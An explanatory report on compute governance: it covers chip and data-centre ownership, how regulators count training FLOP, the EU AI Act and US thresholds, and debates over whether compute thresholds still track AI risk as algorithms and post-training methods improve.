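# Compute reporting, monitoring and subsidised access as tools for governing AI

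## What compute is and why governments can act on it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the chips that supply it. The most capable models need so much compute that few organisations can build them. Governments have responded by requiring companies to report large clusters of chips and large training runs, paying for researchers' time on such clusters, and barring exports of advanced chips to certain countries. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) grouped these measures into a single approach called compute governance, and argued that it could work where controlling the other inputs to AI would be difficult.

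### How developers make and run a model

Today's AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find good values for these numbers by training the network. A computer passes an example through the network, compares the output with the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this over a very large amount of data. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text.

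The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps in it, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The count rises with the number of parameters and the amount of data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers often don't disclose these numbers, so there may be larger runs.

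Running a trained model for users is called inference. Each answer takes very little compute compared with training, but the total becomes substantial with a billion users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce released models. A rule that applies to a single large training run therefore covers only a modest share of even a leading developer's compute.

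### Chips, clusters and data centres

AI chips are data-centre processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a modern AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so engineers network thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on one task. Clusters sit in data centres, which are buildings or groups of buildings with enough power and cooling to run them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reported that the leading clusters had more than 100,000 chips and hardware costing billions of dollars.

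Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents because chips differ in speed. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. The world's total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the total would reach roughly 40 million by January 2027. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

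The largest data centre by power in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its power capacity for computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee came second with about 946 MW. About one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the two could easily be the reverse. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

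### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from compute providers, companies that lease out AI chips or host them for others. The estimates below combine Epoch AI's figures for compute use in December 2025 with ownership data from its *AI Chip Owners*.

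| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

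Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply. The rest runs advertising and recommendation systems, serves other cloud customers, or belongs to companies in China and elsewhere. An official who questions only the leading developers will therefore probably miss more than half of the chips. Questioning the five largest owners would cover about 71% of them, but these owners often rent their chips to other companies, and they know much less about what a customer does with the chips than about how many it has rented.

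Public bodies own some compute as well, though Sastry and colleagues found that most AI compute is privately owned. The United States has a National AI Research Resource, Britain an AI Research Resource and the European Union its EuroHPC programme. AI compute is also unevenly spread between countries. About 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, by Epoch AI's count from customs and production data.

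### The argument for acting on compute

Sastry and colleagues start from compute's role in AI's progress. The amount developers used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Better chips account for only some of this growth, since the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. The rest came from buying many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

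Developers spent the money because more compute produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that describe this relationship. A language model's error in predicting text falls along a power law as training compute rises, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. The laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

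Sastry and colleagues expect AI law, like most product law, to deal with sale and use, but they give two reasons why this will not be enough. First, regulators will not find every copy of a model. A finished model is a file that anyone who has it can run on relatively few chips, and thieves can take even a model that its developer never released. Second, some harms do not depend on how widely a model is run. A single user who gets the design of a pathogen from a model can pass that design to anyone.

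If a finished model is hard to control, a government has to look at what goes into making it. Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the trained model itself, on four properties: whether outsiders can detect it, whether its holder can keep others from using it, whether it can be measured, and whether only a few firms supply it.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
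| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgement, but they reflect a difference between physical objects and information. Once a dataset, an algorithm or a model's weights are public, people can copy them at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place at a time, and the capacity one user is using is unavailable to others.

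**Detectability.** In 2024 Sastry and colleagues' example of a large cluster was an Amazon system of 20,000 H100s, drawing more than 25 MW. New Carlisle is about forty times as large. Epoch AI, which has no legal powers, finds such sites through company announcements, permits and satellite images, and often infers their power from visible cooling equipment. It concentrates on sites of roughly 100 MW and more, and smaller ones are harder to find. At the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for a server with eight H100s, 100 MW could feed some 78,000 chips. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so an outside observer could now miss a cluster that would have rivalled the world's largest then. Seeing a building also does not show what it is used for, since the same hall may hold a training run, a chatbot's servers or ordinary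 cloud work.

Compute is **excludable** because whoever holds a chip controls the network through which users send it instructions, and can disconnect them. Keeping chips out of a whole country is much harder. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is a small share of the world stock of over 15 million, but it would be about a third of China's total compute. It would also be enough to supply a leading developer, since it is slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the time.

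**Quantifiability.** An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips and look up their rated speed. Outsiders have to rely on less accurate estimates. Those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which draw on company revenue, analysts and press reports, mostly carry an error of about 1.5 times in either direction. Use is harder to estimate than sales. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Google has that information, which is a good part of the case for making companies report. Even with reporting, rated speeds would overstate the computation done, because real workloads run below them.

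**Supply chain concentration.** TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. It relies on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Chip design is less concentrated than it appeared in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. That market excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. When those are included, Nvidia's share of computing capacity at the end of 2025 was a little over 66%. Google, the largest owner of compute according to Epoch AI, relies mainly on its own designs. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, builds chips through a separate Chinese supply chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips sold in 2025. Only the few governments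 with authority over these firms can use the bottlenecks, so other governments have to work with the data centres and companies in their own countries.

The argument also has limits, because better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the full paper's nineteen authors, including Heim and Anderljung, accepts this but argues that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as using more compute keeps improving models. That reply holds for policies aimed at the most advanced models, but it is weaker for a danger that appears at a fixed level of ability, because each year more people can afford to reach that level.

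Other models need little compute to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. A compute rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Heim and colleagues also warn that monitoring can expose trade secrets and personal data, and that control over compute can entrench the power of whoever holds it. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and the summary describes suspicion for that reason as healthy.

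### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that control over compute gives a government three capacities. One is visibility, the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Governments gain visibility through reporting and monitoring. Developers declare their large training runs, compute providers identify their customers and report heavy use, and officials compare these reports with other evidence.

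Allocation is the ability to influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom. A government exercises it through subsidised access, by giving chosen users free or discounted compute or by paying for the compute they use. Those users might be university researchers who cannot afford commercial prices, or teams working on defences against AI misuse.

Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule. A government can deny the rule-breaker compute by blocking the sale of chips or ordering a provider to close a customer's account. The categories overlap, since withholding compute is, as Sastry and colleagues observe, a form of allocation as well as enforcement. When they wrote, governments were already using reporting duties, subsidies and export controls, while some proposals for controls built into the chips still needed basic research.

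A ban shows how much these capacities depend on one another. Suppose a government forbids training runs above a compute threshold unless the developer has first met certain safety conditions, and a developer rents 50,000 chips and starts one anyway. Satellite images of the data centre show no change. Heim and colleagues note that the data centre's operator knows how many chips a customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster, and that inference needs constant traffic whereas training usually draws on data stored on site. Only the developer knows for certain what it is training. If neither company has to report, the government does not know whom to penalise or which account to close. Reporting also depends on penalties, because a provider that faces none for staying silent has little reason to report one of its best customers.

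## Counting the compute in a training run

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, so a government that sets one has to tell developers how to count. Developers can calculate the total from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Both calculations are short, but deciding which computation belongs to the run is harder, because a modern model goes through several kinds of training and often learns from the output of other models.

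### Counting from the model

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

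The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters, so only the parameters used per token should be counted. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion of them per token, entering 2 trillion gives a result twenty times the correct figure.

The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, estimates how much this matters for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the model's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used passages of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed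 calculation.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, but an outsider usually can't, because developers tend to treat the number of parameters and the amount of training data as trade secrets.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips, and Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. A developer that runs 16,000 H100s for 77 days (6.65 million seconds) at 34% utilisation uses 16,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (6.65 × 10⁶), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as for the 400-billion-parameter model above.

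The company that owns the chips can make this estimate too. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. For a rough estimate, a compute provider takes the number of chips and hours from its billing records and assumes a utilisation rate. For a finer one, it measures the chips' activity through their built-in performance counters, memory traffic or power consumption. Either figure is only an upper limit for any single training run, since the customer may have used the same chips for several jobs.

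Utilisation is the weak point of the rough estimate. If an official knows the chips and the dates but utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the highest estimate of compute is three times the lowest. The developer has logs that narrow this range.

### When the two counts disagree

Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For some models the gap was much wider.

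The two figures can differ for several reasons. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which is extra work that the formula leaves out. An analyst may have used the chip's 16-bit speed for a run that used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Or the developer may have applied the formula to the main training stage and forgotten the later ones. In that case the hardware figure will usually be higher, which makes it a useful check on a declaration.

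Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and use their geometric mean. If one is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within about 20% of each. This is a convenient way to settle on a single number, but if the lower estimate omits a stage of training, the mean still leaves out part of that stage's compute. A regulator would learn more by asking the developer to explain why the estimates differ.

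The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose how to estimate compute, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Developers must write down their assumptions and report the result to two significant figures.

Whether a 30% error is tolerable depends on how close the run is to the threshold. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used fifty times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and no plausible error would bring it under. But if a run is estimated at 8 × 10²⁴, a true figure 30% higher would be just over the threshold. A regulator could reasonably ask to see the calculation for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴. The error is small compared with the growth of the largest training runs, which takes about two months to reach 30% at a rate of fivefold a year.

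### What belongs in the count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the "cumulative" compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and it puts its strictest duties on providers of such models. The preamble to the Act mentions pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, but leaves most cases open. The European Commission's guidelines address these cases, with a general rule of counting all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

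| Compute spent on | Counted towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training the model itself, at every stage | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including data the developer discarded |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Yes |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No, if they contributed only lessons for the staff |
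| Training a larger model from which this one was distilled | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and other tests | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, developers count only the compute that directly contributed to changing the model's parameters.

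In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives scores, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, mainly to improve the model's reasoning. The simple formula counts the operations used for learning but omits those used to write the attempts. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if a model writes ten answers and learns from only one, writing takes about 20 operations per parameter for every six used for learning.

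The imbalance can be far greater. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

The Commission's list does not name reinforcement learning. The general rule clearly covers the compute used for learning, and the rule on synthetic data appears to cover the compute used to generate the model's attempts. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten, and counts the compute used to generate all 100.

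**Synthetic data.** Erben and colleagues wanted to exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because a dataset can serve many models, an auditor would struggle to tell which model generated it, and a company that makes its own data should not have a higher count than one that buys it. They acknowledged that the Act's preamble suggests including this compute, and the Commission followed the preamble.

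Generating 10 trillion tokens of training data with a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings a developer most of the way to the EU threshold before any training on the data has begun. Under the exception for public data, the developer could apparently remove that amount from its count by publishing the dataset. The Commission made the exception because a developer may not be able to tell such data from everything else on the internet once it is public.

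**Failed runs.** Erben and colleagues also recommended leaving out experiments, which improve a developer's methods in much the same way as reading other people's research. Judging by OpenAI's spending on experiments, a released model's FLOP count may be a small part of the compute used to develop it. But if a new run starts from the weights of an earlier run, the earlier compute counts too, even if the earlier run was abandoned. Without that rule, a company could divide one large run into several small ones.

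In **distillation**, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The compute that trained the teacher does not count toward the student's total, which is probably the biggest weakness of FLOP as a measure of what a model can do. Suppose a student with 50 billion parameters trains only on 5 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Training the student takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the data takes another 4 × 10²⁴, which the developer would have to include if the data stays private. The total of 5.5 × 10²⁴ is below the EU threshold, although training the teacher took 3.6 × 10²⁵.

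Counting the teacher's compute in full would also be a problem, because it could put dozens of small models over the threshold even though most of them are far weaker than the teacher. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify that.

Developers sometimes build a model by merging the weights of several others. The European Commission adds up the compute used to train all of them, so a model merged from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each counts as 10²⁶ FLOP. If the ten were combined into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because they think combining models adds little ability. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

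**Low-precision arithmetic.** Halving the length of the numbers a chip processes roughly doubles its speed. The Commission counts every operation as one, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of operations are nearly equally capable at 16 and 32 bits. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore reach a FLOP threshold in about half the time on the same chips.

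The count continues after release, because the European Commission treats everything a developer does after the main pre-training run starts, including post-release updates, as work on the same model. A model that starts at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ in later training crosses the threshold, so a developer near the line has to keep a running total.

### Models built on another company's model

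Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained. Under the test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because processing the same data takes more compute with a larger model. If a modification retrains all of a model's parameters, using a third of the original compute means training on roughly a third as much data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 5 trillion, far more than companies normally use for fine-tuning. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes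 it as forward-looking.

Lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025) report seeing fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute quickly make a material difference to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues cite research in which a small model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is only an indication of that. The Commission could therefore treat a smaller modification as a new model, but a company that relies on the published figure will not expect it to.

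The rule also gives odd results for the largest models. A company that modifies a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can use up to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP before it reaches the threshold, seventeen times the amount at which a newly trained model falls under the strictest duties. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a fiftieth of the threshold in the example. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³ FLOP. The threshold can therefore depend on whether the original developer has published its training compute.

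### Converting between thresholds

Some rules set their thresholds in FLOP for a training run. Others use the speed of a cluster or total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same.

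Speed and TPP describe what a cluster can do in a second, so converting them into a training run's total FLOP requires assumptions about utilisation and time. The table is based on H100s at 989 trillion FLOP per second, 34% utilisation and a run of 90 days. Under these assumptions, one chip performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Threshold or training run | H100s | Peak FLOP per second | TPP | FLOP in 90 days |
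|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU line for general-purpose models | 38 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 605,000 | 10²³ |
| US line of November 2026 for data centres | 760 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 12 million | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| EU fallback line for modifying a model with systemic risk | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 20 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU line for systemic risk | 3,800 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 61 million | 10²⁵ |
| US reporting line of 2023 for training runs (since revoked) | 38,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 605 million | 10²⁶ |
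| US reporting line of 2023 for clusters (since revoked) | 101,000 | 10²⁰ | 1.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 190,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 3 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The US threshold of 12 million TPP comes from a rule on data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarised the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is far lower than the other US threshold for clusters. A cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 34 days, while one at 12 million TPP would take more than twelve years.

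The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and arithmetic precision. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 65,000 H100s at 20% utilisation and about 22,000 at 60%. With 8-bit arithmetic and the original 34% utilisation, it needs about 19,000. Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 for 90 days at 34% utilisation. They don't state a peak speed, but their figure would fit a chip with about 630 trillion FLOP per second. At the H100's 989 trillion, 60,000 chips would finish the run in about 57 days.

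The length of a training run matters just as much, and the developer chooses it. A company with 19,000 H100s can reach 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic by training for six months instead of three. To identify which clusters could cross a training threshold, an official therefore has to assume a maximum run length. The longer that maximum, the smaller the clusters that could cross the threshold.

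## Setting the threshold that triggers a duty

A government that regulates AI by training compute has to choose the amount at which a duty begins. Most laws that use such a threshold set it at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold determines how many models officials have to supervise. It also goes out of date, because the largest training runs keep growing and developers keep getting more capability from each operation.

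### The thresholds so far

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
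| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Export controls on the weights of unpublished models | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety information and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

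The American order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was aimed at future models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, found that no model had been officially reported above it by July 2024, though several had probably passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. California and New York kept the 10²⁶ threshold in their own laws and added a revenue test. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama, Chen and Xu (2026), covers both state laws and Illinois' SB 315.

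### The case for a first filter

An official who wants to find dangerous models has to decide which ones to examine before knowing what they can do. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available basis for that decision. It is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and compute providers can check it without seeing the model's design. Developers also can't easily game it, because using less compute with the same method produces a weaker model.

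Training compute also correlates with cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10²⁶ run about $70 million, assuming cheap rented H100s and excluding staff and experiments. A threshold in that range spares most universities and small companies, but it will spare fewer as better chips make training cheaper.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is only a rough measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

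Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold to select models for closer examination, and the results of that examination to choose the safeguards the developer needs. A cruder measure should trigger a lighter duty. EU law already works this way for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose. An AI developer whose model crosses the threshold might have to notify the government and test for dangerous capabilities. It could also have to protect the model's weights during training, provided it is allowed to relax that protection if the tests find little danger.

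The EU AI Act follows this design only in part. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing 10²⁵ FLOP. But crossing that threshold also triggers duties to reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler want the Act's codes of practice to adjust those duties based on evaluation results.

Without some filter, a government would have to demand dangerous-capability tests for every new model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that predictably pose no such danger.

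### Hooker's objection and the reply

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that training compute predicts risk poorly and that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. As *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument, the relationship between compute and risk is not stable, more compute does not always mean more risk, and much of a model's capability depends on how people use it after training.

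The evidence supports her on the point that matters most for safety. Prediction error falls steadily as compute rises, but Erben and colleagues report that compute is only weakly related to average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any one task. Governments worry about particular tasks, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network.

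Heim and Koessler agree that the proxy is crude but reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is a filter that only has to select models for closer study. This reply holds up well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose some time and money on paperwork and tests, but poorly for dangerous models below it, which nobody is required to examine. How well a filter works therefore depends on how many dangerous models it misses, and three trends are likely to increase that number.

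### Better algorithms

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026, which about 140 H100s could supply in 90 days. A government that lowered its threshold to follow that capability would soon be regulating university laboratories.

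New data from OpenAI suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examines the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

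How this affects thresholds depends on the cause. The METR chart plots loss against release date, so it does not separate larger training runs from better methods. A compute threshold would register larger runs but not better methods. If better methods caused most of the improvement, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP could now be far more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025. A commenter on the forum LessWrong offers a more ordinary explanation in gw's Shortform (2026), that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, the fast rate of improvement may not last.

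The data weaken one argument against thresholds. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that pre-training might be reaching its limits and that laws based on its scale would then become less effective. OpenAI's pre-training has since improved faster than before.

New methods may also help small developers less than large ones. Davidson (2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*) points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and help more as compute grows. An efficiency gain measured in the largest runs can therefore overstate how far a small run has caught up.

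### Reinforcement learning and inference

Much recent progress has come after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

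In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to that compute, and 14% in the largest general case they knew of. Soon afterwards, about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 went to training after pre-training. In 2025 Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended that the EU count all training that changes the model's parameters, which it now does.

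Counting the compute used in later training solves only part of the problem, because an operation used there can add much more capability than one used in pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 8 × 10²³ of reinforcement learning has a total of 8.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. If its enhancements were worth a fivefold increase, it would perform like a model pre-trained with 4 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements of this kind. With that margin, a government worried about what 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training can produce would set its threshold at 10²⁵.

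Inference compute is harder to include in a threshold. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari finds that the EU and US thresholds do not count this compute, and suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses enough compute at inference.

Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists four ways to get advanced capabilities from a model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using a lot of compute for inference. The EU's rules for cumulative compute should cover much of the first three, since they count later training and the training of any model whose weights went into the new one. They do not cover inference by users.

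A regulator could try to include inference compute in the count, as Transformer suggests, but a developer does not know during training how long users will let the model reason. It makes more sense to evaluate the model with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford, though such an evaluation helps only with models that another trigger has already brought to the regulator's attention.

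The cost of inference is a partial safeguard. Anyone who relies on extra inference compute pays for it with every answer, so large-scale use takes many chips. The safeguard is weaker against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, because they pay for the extra compute only once.

### Capable models trained with little compute

DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 is based, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The simple formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If later training made up a fifth of R1's total, R1 took about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the EU threshold. Yet it was among the most capable reasoning models when it was released. The European Commission can still designate such a model, but it has to learn about the model first, and the compute rule does not require the developer to notify the Commission.

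Specialised biological models such as AlphaFold 2 are a harder case, since they need far less compute still. The American order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for such models, and by one estimate only one model had crossed it by July 2024. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised tools, because researchers have not established scaling laws for them, data quality matters more, and many laboratories can afford the compute. A government worried about these models could instead regulate specific biological capabilities or data.

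### How a fixed number ages

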